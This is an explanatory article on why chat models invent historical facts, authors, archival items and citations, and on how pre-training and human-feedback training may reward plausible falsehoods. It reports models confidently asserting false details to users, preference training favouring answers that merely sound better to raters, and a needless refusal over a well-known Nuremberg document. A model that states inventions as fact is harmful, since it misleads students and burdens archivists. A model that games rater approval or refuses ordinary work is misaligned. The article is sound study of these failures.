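# False historical claims by language models, and why human feedback may not catch them

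## False historical examples, and how a chat model is trained

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to follow the words so far. Chat models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out instructions. When people ask them about history, some of their answers include authors, documents or events that are wrong or never existed. These errors are usually called hallucinations, which are plausible statements by a model that are false or have no basis in any source. They are most common in niche claims, which are specific claims about a person, event or document that few texts mention. One explanation is that the people who score a model's answers during training cannot tell a false obscure fact from a true one, so the training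 rewards whichever answer sounds better.

Lorna Waddington's *The Presence of Absence* (2026), an essay for the Royal Historical Society's blog, documents her own sessions with ChatGPT. Waddington, a historian at the University of Leeds, asked for the precise publication date of *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book of 1938. The answer named Julius Streicher as the author, but he was the publisher, and Ernst Hiemer wrote the book. ChatGPT corrected itself when she pointed this out. In the same session it referred her to an entry about the book in Joseph Goebbels' diary, which she looked up and found. In a later session ChatGPT's answer was that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In a third it offered a link to a supposedly scholarly resource, which turned out to be a neo-Nazi edition with a tribute to the publisher as a martyr.

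Google's Gemini made a worse error when Waddington gave it a passage from *Mein Kampf* and asked for a source analysis. It attributed the passage to *The Future of War* by Liddell Hart, a British military writer, dated it to 1932, and based its interpretation on the invented attribution. *Mein Kampf* is well known, so rarity cannot fully explain the error, although few texts discuss any one passage of the book.

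Waddington writes that she caught the errors about *Der Giftpilz* because she already knew the material. A student, she adds, could easily have come away believing that Streicher wrote the book and that Goebbels never mentioned it, and could have saved a link to neo-Nazi propaganda as a scholarly source. She draws the strong conclusion that only the people who least need the tool can see its failures. Her cases can't establish an error rate, because they are a specialist's selection from a larger number of sessions. She does not oppose the tools, which have led her to Japanese foreign ministry records that she did not know existed.

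A reader without the relevant knowledge can still catch a falsehood by looking it up, if something prompts the search. In *What my students taught me about AI*, the literary scholar Jonathan Bate (2026) describes asking ChatGPT when an orchestra first recorded the magic fire music from Wagner's *Ring*. ChatGPT answered that Richard Strauss had conducted the Leipzig Gewandhaus Orchestra in February 1889 and that the performance was recorded on wax discs. Bate had never heard of this and was surprised enough to check, and he found that there was no such recording. He would have had less reason to check a less surprising claim.

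Knowledge of a field can also lead an expert to reject a correct answer because it is unfamiliar. Mark Humphries, a historian of the Canadian fur trade, asked OpenAI's Astra model who had painted the views in a book published in 1808. According to Qubit's *Nemcsak a matematikát, a történettudományt is forradalmasítja a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the model worked for 22 minutes and named Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot. Humphries had never seen the name in the literature on his own period and assumed it was a hallucination, but the answer was correct. Chabot was a minor French noble who had fled the Revolution, and his travel journal was on microfilm at Cleveland State University. The model traced its answer to a single footnote in a 2014 French doctoral thesis.

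### What archives and libraries receive

Archivists see the same errors when readers ask for the documents. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose archives are among the most used in the world for research, has posted a warning. Its *Important notice* lists invented catalogue numbers, document descriptions and platforms. The organisation adds that a missing document does not mean it is withholding something, which suggests that some readers suspect it is.

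The notice also gives a cause, claiming that generative tools always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. This is a fair description of the risk, but it is not literally true. Waddington's own sessions include refusals. When given a link to the Hossbach Memorandum, a Nuremberg exhibit that undergraduates have studied for decades, one system replied that it was a language model and could not help. Chat models often answer when they should decline, and sometimes decline when they have no need to.

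The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT generated 15 percent of the reference questions it receives by email, according to Vergano's *Scientific American* report, *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*. The estimate includes questions that contain nothing false. Only some of the ChatGPT-generated questions cite works or documents that do not exist, and Vergano reports no figure for them. Popular Science's *Librarians can’t keep up with bad AI* applies the 15 percent to all reference questions, not just emailed ones.

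A librarian also usually can't observe who wrote an email. In its own 2026 post, the Library of Virginia gives no percentage and more cautiously describes a growing number of queries that appear to come from researchers using chat tools, often with citations to nonexistent materials. The 15 percent figure is therefore one library's estimate of its own inbox. It is decent evidence that the problem reaches archives, but not of how often a chat model's historical claims are false.

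Other institutions describe the same trend without giving numbers. Doug McQuirter, reference archivist at the Hagley Museum and Library in Delaware, reports a sharp increase in questions that readers wrote with chatbots. McQuirter writes in *AI for Archival Research?* (2026) that chatbots bring in researchers who might never have noticed the Hagley's collections, and then refer them to items that the library has not yet processed or that do not exist.

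Checking such a request takes far more work than making it. In the Encyclopedia of Arkansas post *How Much Can You Trust AI?*, Guy Lancaster, who edits the encyclopedia, gives an example. A reader asked him for a newspaper article that linked the bank robber "Pretty Boy" Floyd to a killing in central Arkansas in 1913, and insisted that one of the encyclopedia's entries cited it. Floyd would have been nine years old. Lancaster searched two large collections of digitised newspapers anyway, found nothing, and then learned that the reader had got the article from ChatGPT.

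Emilia Marcyk, head of reference at the Michigan State University Libraries, explains in WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026) that she cannot definitively prove that an article does not exist, only that it is not where she would expect to find it. For a published article this is usually good enough, because a journal has volumes, issues and page numbers. But niche historical claims rely heavily on unique records such as letters and diaries, which may sit uncatalogued in a box. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano that it is much harder to prove that such a record does not exist.

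### Supplying a false example, and accepting one

The word "hallucination" covers several different things, and an invented event helps to distinguish them. The "Dock Hill miners' strike" comes from *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), a standardised test built from more than 60,000 names of things that do not exist. Jung and Gonen made event names by recombining pieces of real ones, and kept only those with no exact match in a vast collection of texts. Marcyk's difficulty applies here too. Jung and Gonen acknowledge that a real strike would pass the filter if no text in the collection mentioned it, so "does not exist" means "has left no trace where one would expect it".

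Suppose a student asks a chat model for an example of a strike in which miners won recognition of their union, and the model offers the Dock Hill miners' strike of 1893, which never happened. The model has supplied a false example. Suppose instead that the student has come across the name somewhere and asks why the Dock Hill miners' strike failed. This question contains a false premise, something untrue that a question takes for granted, and a model that explains the defeat has failed to flag it. The model could have answered the first question correctly by naming a famous strike, but a correct answer to the second has to contradict the question.

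A false example that a chatbot gives one user can become a premise in a later question to another chatbot. Lancaster's reader got the Floyd article from ChatGPT and presented it to him as an established fact. If she had asked a second chatbot about it, her question would have assumed that the article was real.

Lancaster tried something similar on Google. His encyclopedia publishes a joke entry every April Fools' Day, and one is about a poem called "The Possum". He asked whether any Arkansas poet might have influenced Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Google's AI-written answer treated the influence as real and credited the poem to Albert Pike, whom the joke presents only as its publisher. It also moved the possum from a jug of moonshine to the entrance of the room. The encyclopedia marks the entry as a joke. However, the question only hinted at a false answer, and the system had a web page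 to draw on, so the case is weak evidence about closed-book answers, which a model gives from what it has learned, without search or documents. By contrast, when Humphries offered Astra his own guesses about the artist, the model did not adopt them.

Lacking a fact is also a different problem from failing to disclose the gap. A model "knows" a fact, in the limited sense used here, if it can reliably produce the fact when asked. It can't do this for most niche claims, because its training left too little information behind. This ignorance is harmless by itself, since a model with no information about a strike could answer that it has none. The harm comes when the answer gives no sign of the gap. More text or access to a library catalogue may supply the missing facts, but teaching a model to disclose gaps is a separate task, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

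ChatGPT's denial of the Goebbels entry shows how hard it can be to tell what has gone wrong. ChatGPT had given the correct reference in an earlier session, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the denial well. The two sessions may have used different versions of the model, or only one may have included a web search. The model may also recall the fact on some occasions and not on others.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right. Confidence can mean what the model states in words or a figure that researchers compute from its internal probabilities, and the two can differ. Waddington's complaint that true and false answers came with identical confidence is about the wording, and the internal probabilities may have differed.

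Abstention means saying that one does not know, or declining to give the specific fact that the question asks for. A model can be well calibrated and still never abstain, for example if it gives a date in which it has only 20 percent confidence. A model that always abstains makes no false claims but is useless. A model that says "I know of no Dock Hill miners' strike" admits a gap in its knowledge, whereas the denial "there was never a strike at Dock Hill" is a historical claim that could itself be false, as ChatGPT's statement about Goebbels was.

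### How developers make a chat model

Training begins with a phase developers call pre-training, in which, according to OpenAI, the program learns to predict the next word in a sentence from a great deal of internet text. The program receives the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word. An automatic procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the word that actually follows slightly more probable. The procedure repeats this on an enormous scale. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text in the training data.

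The result is a base model, which has learned only to predict text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Given the words "The Dock Hill miners' strike began in", it will probably continue with a year or a season, because that is what follows such words in books and newspapers.

Post-training covers all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. People write many of these examples, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists human trainers among the sources of the company's data. The model is still trained to predict text, but on a much smaller, selected set. It learns the tone, length and level of detail of a helpful reply, and whether replies ever admit to not knowing something. If every example answers its question in full, the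 model has no example to imitate of a reply pointing out that, say, the strike in a question was invented.

Next, the model generates two or more answers to the same question, and a rater (a person who compares or scores answers to produce training data) picks the better one. A rater might see two answers about Dock Hill, one giving the year, the grievance and the name of the mine's owner, and another in which the model says it can find no such strike. The rater is in the position of Waddington's student, perhaps with a search engine and a few minutes to spare. Only experiments with raters can show how many such inventions they notice.

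People cannot judge every answer that a model produces in training, so developers train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict which answers raters will prefer. It learns from the raters' past choices and gives each answer to a question a score. Features that raters consistently liked raise the score, but the reward model has no access to the raters' reasons. If raters chose answers because they were true, and true answers also tended to be specific, the reward model may learn to give specific answers higher scores.

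In the last step, the chat model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Collecting the comparisons, training the reward model and applying reinforcement learning together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Preference training is a broader term for training a model towards answers that raters prefer, or that a reward model standing in for them scores highly. It includes methods that learn directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

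A false claim about Dock Hill could therefore come from the base model, the example answers or the raters' choices, and researchers cannot tell which from the finished chat model alone. To attribute the claim to RLHF, they have to compare the same model before and after that stage. OpenAI, however, credited RLHF with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs when it launched ChatGPT in 2022.

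Recent models also undergo another kind of training. In its documentation for GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before they answer. The reward in such training often comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct, which needs no rater. Preference training has continued as well. Anthropic's August 2026 summary for Claude Opus 5 still lists preference data for reinforcement learning.

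## Why models learn rare historical facts badly

A base model learns history only from its training text, which covers the past very unevenly. Thousands of pages give the year of the Battle of Waterloo, while the year a small colliery changed owners may appear in one local newspaper. Each page that repeats a fact pushes the model's weights in much the same direction, so a common fact changes them far more than a rare one does. Where the training text is public, researchers can measure the effect by counting how often a fact appears in it and then asking the model about that fact.

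### Accuracy and repetition

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used software to identify the people, places and things mentioned in each training document. For each question in two standard sets of factual questions, they counted the documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This count is a rough measure of how many documents contain the fact. When the team read one such document for each of 300 questions, 33 percent contained enough to answer the question and another 27 percent contained something relevant.

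The largest version of BLOOM, a model with public training text, has 176 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Without looking anything up, it answered 25 percent of the questions correctly when about ten training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55 percent when ten thousand did. On the most common facts, it was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM, which has 560 million parameters.

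When fewer than five documents mentioned a question's subject and answer together, accuracy no longer rose with the number of documents that mentioned the subject alone. A model may therefore have been trained on many documents about a king and still not have learned his physician's name. Gemini's false attribution of a passage from *Mein Kampf* fits this pattern.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models do worse on rare facts because the questions are harder, rather than because the facts appear less often in training. People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the rare questions, so those questions were not unusually difficult. The team then trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters, and a second one on the same data after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30 percent of the text. The second model did much worse on questions that had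 originally had many relevant documents. The two models hardly differed on rare questions, because the first had seldom answered them correctly either. The second model also had fewer training steps and was slightly worse in general, but this would not explain why its accuracy fell mainly on common facts.

Mallen and colleagues (2023), working independently, also found that accuracy rose strongly with a subject's popularity on Wikipedia, which they used as a stand-in for its frequency in training text.

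Kandpal and colleagues doubted that larger models or more text would solve the problem of rare facts. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. Extending that trend, they estimated that a model would need a quintillion parameters to match people on such questions, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as a quadrillion. Even the lower figure is more than 5,000 times the size of the largest BLOOM, so the estimate is weak evidence. Their evidence about text is stronger. They compared five large public collections and found that a fact rare in one was usually rare in the others, so adding another collection of the same kind would mostly add more pages about well-known events such as Waterloo.

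### Newer measurements

The relation also holds in models more recent than BLOOM. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The number of published works per topic ranged from fewer than 50 to millions. An automatic checker searched library databases for each reference, compared its title, authors, year, publisher or journal, and identifier with any match, and scored it from 0 to 1. This task is closer than a trivia quiz to the librarians' problem with invented citations.

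For 16 models of known size, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the scores followed a simple formula:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters and S is the number of published works on the topic. α, β and γ are constants that the researchers fitted to the data, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Model size and topic together explained 60 percent of the variation in scores, and 74 to 94 percent within any one model family.

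On the steep middle part of the curve, a Llama model ten times larger scored about 0.22 higher, while a literature ten times larger added about 0.08. At those rates, a tenfold increase in model size would roughly offset a literature several hundred times smaller. The comparison is rough because the two slopes come from separate fits, but it is far more encouraging than the extrapolation from BLOOM. The task was also easier in one respect than answering a student's question about a particular strike, because each model chose which references to give and could favour those it recalled best.

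Smith and colleagues offer a possible mechanism. A network has far fewer independent directions for storing information than there are facts in its training text, so it stores many facts in overlapping form, which researchers call superposition. When the model retrieves one fact, the others interfere. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, extra parameters reduce the interference, and the model recalls the fact if the signal is stronger than the interference. The fitted curve is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it, because other mechanisms could produce the same shape.

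The only refusal in 912 combinations of model and topic came from GPT-5 Nano, on biometric voter registration. However, the instructions told the models to provide only the list, without commentary, so they had little opportunity to express doubt.

A developer might try to teach a model missing facts by training it further on documents about the subject. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that models trained this way learned little or nothing about entities that had been rare in their original training, and no model ever learned some of them. Recall of facts about common entities improved for a few passes through the documents and then declined. In a longer run with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, factual recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, although the model did not get worse at predicting the documents. The experiments trained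 only a small set of added parameters, and full retraining of a larger model might do better.

Familiarity with a name does not affect every task. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the names in 100 documents with fictitious ones and tested whether a model then answered questions about the documents less accurately. If familiarity helped, replacing common names should have reduced accuracy most, but the change in accuracy was not clearly related to how common the original names were (a correlation of −0.10, with a margin of error that includes zero). The model was given the documents, so the result concerns reading and does not contradict the findings on closed-book recall.

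The frequency studies don't cover the rarest facts. Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions for which they counted no relevant documents, because a zero usually meant that their software had missed something. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), which distinguishes how often a person or place appears from how often one particular name for it does, also leaves out counts of zero. But a fact recorded only in a letter that no one has digitised would have a true count of zero. A model can only infer such a fact, guess or decline to answer, and separate mathematical work explains why a base model so often guesses.

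### Why a good predictor makes false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers argue that pre-training would lead to errors of this kind even if every sentence in the training text were true.

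They compare producing statements with the apparently easier task of judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The task is to label each statement valid or invalid. Any language model can serve as the judge, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to label a statement valid if its probability exceeds one divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. The share of wrong labels is the misclassification rate, and the rate at which the same model produces falsehoods obeys this inequality:

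error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements ÷ falsehoods) − miscalibration

If the rule labels a falsehood valid, the model has given that falsehood a probability above the threshold. That probability is also how often the model will produce the falsehood, so every such mistake adds to the false statements in its output.

The rule labels a true statement invalid when the model gives it a probability below the threshold. Suppose such statements make up a tenth of real text. If the model is calibrated, about a tenth of its output must also be statements below the threshold. There are too few true statements with such low probabilities to make up much of that tenth, so most of it is false.

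The factor of two arises because half of the test statements are true and half are false. Where the training text gives no clue, the judge does no better than chance and mislabels half the statements. Doubling that error rate gives 100%, so a calibrated model will be wrong almost every time.

The two corrections are usually small. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of valid statements to false ones is tiny, even when "I don't know" counts as a second valid answer. Miscalibration here means only the difference between the share of real text above the threshold and the share of the model's own output above it. If the two shares differed, the model's predictions would improve if the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold were raised or lowered together. Pre-training adjusts the model to make this kind of improvement, so the difference should be small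 by the end.

This argument applies to any system that closely fits the distribution of text, whether or not it produces one word at a time. A model that always abstained would avoid these errors, but it would predict what people write very poorly.

### Facts that appear once

The argument is strongest for what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. In their definition, each question has one right answer, chosen at random from equally likely candidates, and knowing one answer doesn't help predict another. Birthdays come close to this, because a model that has read a million people's birthdays has learned almost nothing about the next person's.

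A model's error rate on rare historical facts depends on how many of them the training text states only once. The singleton rate is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data. Suppose ten sentences give birthdays. Seven give Einstein's, and the other three each give a different obscure person's. Three of the four people appear only once, but the singleton rate is 30 percent because it is a share of the ten sentences.

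The singleton rate comes from a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. Suppose a historian copies one name from each of 1,000 randomly chosen letters in a large collection, and 300 of the names turn up only once. Turing's method estimates about a 30 percent chance that the name copied from the next letter will be new to the list. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. The method uses names that appear only once because a sample with many of them has probably missed many other names.

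Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, connected this estimate to language models. If 30 percent of the training examples are singletons, about 30 percent of further examples will state facts that the training text never contained. A calibrated base model must make claims absent from its training text about as often as real text does. It cannot tell which of these claims are true, and far more of them are false.

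The 2025 paper extends the result to questions and to replies of "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

N is the number of training examples, ln is the natural logarithm, and W is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. With a million examples, a singleton rate of 0.30 and 364 wrong answers to every question, 2/W is about 0.005. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so the numerator of the next fraction is about 118. Dividing that by the square root of a million, 1,000, gives 0.118. The error rate is at least 0.30 − 0.005 − 0.118, or about 0.18, minus the miscalibration term.

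The term with N accounts for chance in which examples the training text contains, and it shrinks as N grows. With 100 million examples and the same singleton rate, the minimum rises to about 0.28. With 100,000, the term is larger than the singleton rate, so the formula sets no minimum. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated models have error rates not much above the singleton rate. With a million examples, the best of these models would be wrong at most about 31 percent of the time.

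These percentages cover all the questions, including the easy ones. A model with an overall error rate of 18 percent might answer every question about Einstein correctly and fail nearly every time on people its training text never mentions. More training text does not necessarily fix this. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many natural collections a constant fraction of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows, and that developers also remove duplicates from training text.

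### How well history fits the theory

The theorem applies to closed-book answers because it describes a base model that can use only its training examples. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users ask about topics in the same proportions as the text discusses them. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors in practice, because real text contains legends and mistakes and real users ask odd questions.

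The assumption that facts follow no pattern is harder to defend for history. A charter that names a king must normally date from his reign, and a soldier's letter about a battle can't be earlier than the battle. If such clues place a charter within a twelve-year reign, only eleven wrong years remain, 2/W rises to 0.18, and the minimum error rate in the worked example falls to almost zero. One question like this is enough to weaken the result for the whole set of questions, because W is the number of wrong answers to the question that has the fewest.

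The model's actual error rate may fall much less than the formula's lower bound. If the model picks one of the twelve possible years at random, it is still wrong eleven times out of twelve, but the bound is too loose to show this. Context also changes the kind of error, since a wrong date within the right reign is harder to notice than one from the wrong century. If the clues are strong enough to settle the answer, the model can infer a date it never read, and the theory gives no reason to expect a mistake.

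Still, some historical details are close to arbitrary. The day a clerk signed a letter, the name of a mine owner's agent and the shelfmark of a diary are hard to infer from other facts. The artist's identity, which Astra gave Humphries and traced to one footnote in a French thesis, was nearly a singleton.

Invented books and articles, however, fit the theory badly. Kalai and Vempala observe that publications usually appear many times, in other works' footnotes, on their authors' web pages and in indexes. They conclude that there is no statistical need for a model to invent them, and they suggest limited capacity as one alternative cause. The strong effect of model size that Smith and colleagues found for scholarly references supports the capacity explanation. The singleton formula can't account for that effect because it contains no term for model size. False references to articles and to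 unpublished letters may therefore have different causes, and using a larger model should reduce those to articles more.

Kalai and colleagues cite a follow-up by Miao and Kearns (2025), an empirical study of hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration. Applying the formula to history would require counting the singletons among historical facts in a model's training text. The developers of the leading commercial models do not publish that text, so the 0.30 above is an illustration, not an estimate.

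Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable, despite the title of *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The theorem in that paper applies only to calibrated models. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated in the theorem's sense because its output doesn't match the distribution of ordinary text. Post-training can also make a chat model less calibrated, as reinforcement learning did with GPT-4. The theorem therefore explains why a base model makes false statements, but not why a finished assistant still does. Kalai and colleagues attribute the assistant's errors largely to exam-style grading that gives no credit for admitting doubt.

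### What tests of historical knowledge show

Trivia questions and birthdays are not a good sample of history. *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues) presents a test built from the Seshat Global History Databank, where historians and research assistants have recorded facts about more than 600 past societies. The test uses 36,000 of these records, mostly from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. A typical question asks whether a society had writing at a given time. The model must choose between "present", "absent", "inferred present" and "inferred absent". The inferred answers mean that historians have only indirect evidence.

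The team ran seven models in August 2024. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to each of the four answers so that a model can't score well by always choosing the most common one. Guessing would score 25 percent. Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.6 percent and GPT-4 Turbo, the best, scored 46.0 percent. On a simpler test with only "present" and "absent" as answers, the best score was 63.2 percent, against 50 for guessing, so separating direct from indirect evidence was not the only difficulty. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 95.8 percent on a widely used test of high-school world history. Developers have since replaced these models.

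GPT-4 Turbo's scores by region and period only partly fit the frequency studies. It scored lowest on Oceania (38.0 percent) and below its average on sub-Saharan Africa, as one would expect if less text covers these regions. But it scored higher on Latin America (49.2 percent) than on Europe (44.4 percent). It also scored 55.3 percent for 8000 to 6000 BCE and only 38.7 percent for 1500 to 2000 CE, although far more text covers the later period.

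Hauser and colleagues suggest that models do worse on recent history because it is more complex. Models may also do better on early periods because they can infer many of the answers without having read them. For example, knowing that a society lived in 7000 BCE is enough to rule out writing. The scoring method may also inflate results for the earliest periods. Two models scored exactly 33.3 percent for 10,000 to 8000 BCE, which a model would get by always giving the same answer if only three of the four possible answers were ever correct for that period.

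A multiple-choice test also gives a model no chance to invent an answer. In *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, the historian Daniel Hutchinson (2026) compares five history benchmarks and argues that their design largely determines how competent models appear. He says scores fall sharply when the questions can't have been in the training data, when they cover the whole world instead of the West, and when models must write an answer instead of choosing one. His criticism of multiple choice is convincing, and the gap between GPT-4 Turbo's two scores fits the rest of his argument. However, the high-school test and HiST-LLM differ in difficulty as well as geography, so the gap doesn't show which matters more. Hutchinson also concludes that current frontier models can't reason historically, but the journal accepted his article in January 2026, so this conclusion doesn't cover models released since.

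In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) had people judge the written, closed-book answers of 17 models on a benchmark of 827 questions in Arabic. An answer counted as a hallucination if it confidently stated something false, but not if the model admitted that it did not know or answered cautiously. About 240 of the questions are labelled historical because they require knowledge of people, events or facts from before 1999.

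GPT-5 had the lowest rate of factual hallucination, at 25.2 percent on all questions and 29.2 percent on the historical ones. Claude Opus 4 had rates of 33.0 and 37.5 percent. Noon, an Arabic model, had the highest rates, at 85.0 and 90.4 percent. Fourteen of the 17 models did worse on the historical questions than overall, with differences from less than one percentage point to almost eight.

These rates do not estimate how often the models hallucinate in normal use, because Alansari and Luqman chose questions that were likely to cause hallucinations. From a larger pool, they kept 327 questions on which at least three of the same 17 models had hallucinated, and then wrote 500 more aimed at the weaknesses they had observed. The comparison between historical and other questions is more informative, but it does not separate history from culture. About 150 of the historical questions also concern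 Arab culture, and most models hallucinated even more often on cultural questions than on historical ones. One question is about what Gulf pearl divers called the payment they received in the middle of the season. Alansari and Luqman suggest that such terms rarely appear in modern training text, which is plausible, but they did not count how often the terms appear.

Alansari and Luqman also measured how far the models' errors overlap. For each pair of models, they divided the number of questions on which both hallucinated by the number on which at least one did. The overlap was 69.8 percent for two Qwen models, 65.8 percent for two DeepSeek models and 61.6 percent for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's overlap with most other models was below 35 percent, which they interpret as a sign that its errors are more distinctive.

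That interpretation is doubtful because the measure depends heavily on how often each model errs. GPT-5 hallucinated on about 25 percent of the questions and GPT-o3 on 80 percent, so their overlap could not exceed 31 percent even if GPT-o3 had failed on every question that GPT-5 did. The overlap between the two Claude models is much more informative. If their errors had been unrelated, their error rates of 33 and 36 percent would have produced an overlap of about 21 percent, a third of what Alansari and Luqman found. Some overlap would come from how they selected questions, and some from questions that are hard for any model. But models from one developer probably also share much of their training text, and therefore its gaps.

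A user who checks a doubtful historical claim by asking a related model therefore gets much less than an independent second opinion. But the overlap shows only that two models fail on the same questions. They may give different false answers, since even one model, DeepSeek-V3, gave three different dates for the same birthday.

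## How a model fills a gap with plausible detail

Accounts of strikes have a lot in common. A base model trained on thousands of them learns which grievances, dates, people and outcomes tend to appear together, even if it has learned almost nothing about a particular strike. When a question requires details the model lacks, these patterns still make some words much more probable than others, so the model can produce an answer that reads like a real account.

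### What the type of event supplies

A model asked for an example of a strike in which miners won union recognition might answer: "The Dock Hill miners' strike began in March 1893, when the owner, Thomas Harding, cut wages by 10 percent. About 400 men walked out. Harding brought in replacement workers and the governor sent the militia, but after eleven weeks the company recognised the union." Every detail probably comes from the question or from accounts of other strikes.

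| Detail | Likely origin |
| --- | --- |
| Recognition of the union | The question asked for it |
| Dock Hill | Both words are common in place names |
| 1893 | Many accounts of miners' strikes concern the late nineteenth century, and a depression began in the United States that year |
| Thomas Harding | The name suits a mine owner of the period |
| A 10 percent wage cut | Wage cuts often caused strikes, and accounts tend to give round figures |
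| 400 men, eleven weeks | Both figures are ordinary for a strike at a single mine |
| Replacement workers and militia | Both appear in many accounts of American strikes |

The model produces this answer one token at a time, predicting each token from the prompt and the tokens already written. When the answer needs a year, twenty different years might each have a probability of about 5 percent, and the program picks one. Once the answer contains "1893", a wage cut and a militia become more probable, while a televised appeal by the miners becomes very improbable. The details therefore fit together, and a reader who knows some labour history will find the story plausible, because the model drew on the same regularities that the reader uses to check it. The finished sentence does not show that the year had a probability of only about 5 percent, so 1893 looks as certain as 1815 does in an answer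 about Waterloo.

Wrong answers about real people show similar patterns. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured each answer's popularity by counting the links to it from Wikipedia pages in different languages. When ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5 Turbo) got a birthplace wrong, it usually named one of a few cities, with about 13 different cities for every 100 wrong answers. These wrong cities tended to be more popular than the correct ones, with a median of 186 links compared with 75.

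Ni and colleagues conclude that false answers tend to be more popular than the true ones. This holds for the birthplaces in their data, but their figures for film directors show the opposite. The median director whom ChatGPT wrongly named had 5 links, compared with 21 for the correct director, and there were about 79 different names for every 100 wrong answers. Completion by type, in which the model gives a plausible answer of the right kind, could explain both results. If you know only that a man played professional basketball, a large city is the best guess at his birthplace. No single director is a good guess for an unfamiliar film, so the model may just produce a name that looks like a director's.

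Guesses of this kind are sometimes close to the truth. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) measured how close in *Critical Confabulation*, because they hope models can help scholars fill gaps in the archives. They took the idea from the scholar Saidiya Hartman, who writes about people left out of archives by telling speculative stories that stay within the limits of the evidence. The researchers chose 156 people who appear in a large collection of Black writing but whose names were rare or absent in the public training text of OLMo 2, an open model. OpenAI's o3 model summarised the documents about each person as a timeline, typically of six events. The researchers then hid one event and asked other models to supply it from the rest of the timeline and a range of dates.

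Most models succeeded less than half the time. The best, GPT-5-chat, scored 51.0 percent with the basic instructions and 59.7 percent with the most favourable ones. Telling a model what type of event was missing usually added 2 to 10 percentage points. Averaged over the models, guesses were best for a person's roles, such as posts held (44.8 percent), and worst for beliefs and opinions (24.9 percent).

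The scores overstate how often the guesses were true. Sui and colleagues counted a guess as correct if software rated it close enough in meaning to the hidden event, so it could still contain a wrong name or place. Even by this standard, at least 15 of the 19 models failed on 38.5 percent of the events. A model that fills in an undocumented life from the facts around it will therefore often be wrong, even with far more context than a student's one-line question provides.

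A request for several examples makes invention more likely. Suppose a student asks for five strikes in which miners won recognition and the model can recall only two. It can stop after two, repeat itself, include strikes that don't fit the description, or invent three. A list introduced as having five examples nearly always has five, so after two numbered entries the most probable continuation is a third. If each of the last three entries has a 20 percent chance of being real and fitting the description, the chance that the whole list is correct is below 1 percent.

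The true entries also make the false ones more convincing. A model will probably list its best-known examples first, so a student who checks the first two and finds them genuine has some reason to trust the rest. This account of lists is an inference from how prediction works. The closest evidence is that Smith and colleagues got almost no refusals in their test of scholarly references, though their instructions discouraged comment. Asking for "up to five" examples at least makes a shorter list an acceptable answer.

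### When a common fact displaces a rare one

A model can also give a false answer about something its training text covered, because a more common fact has similar wording. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, describe a model that named Kim Jong Un as a famous singer in North Korea. The words "North Korea" had outweighed "singer". In another case, DeepSeek-V3 wrongly credited a real paper with "Scaling Laws" in its title to Kaplan, who wrote a different and better-known paper on scaling laws.

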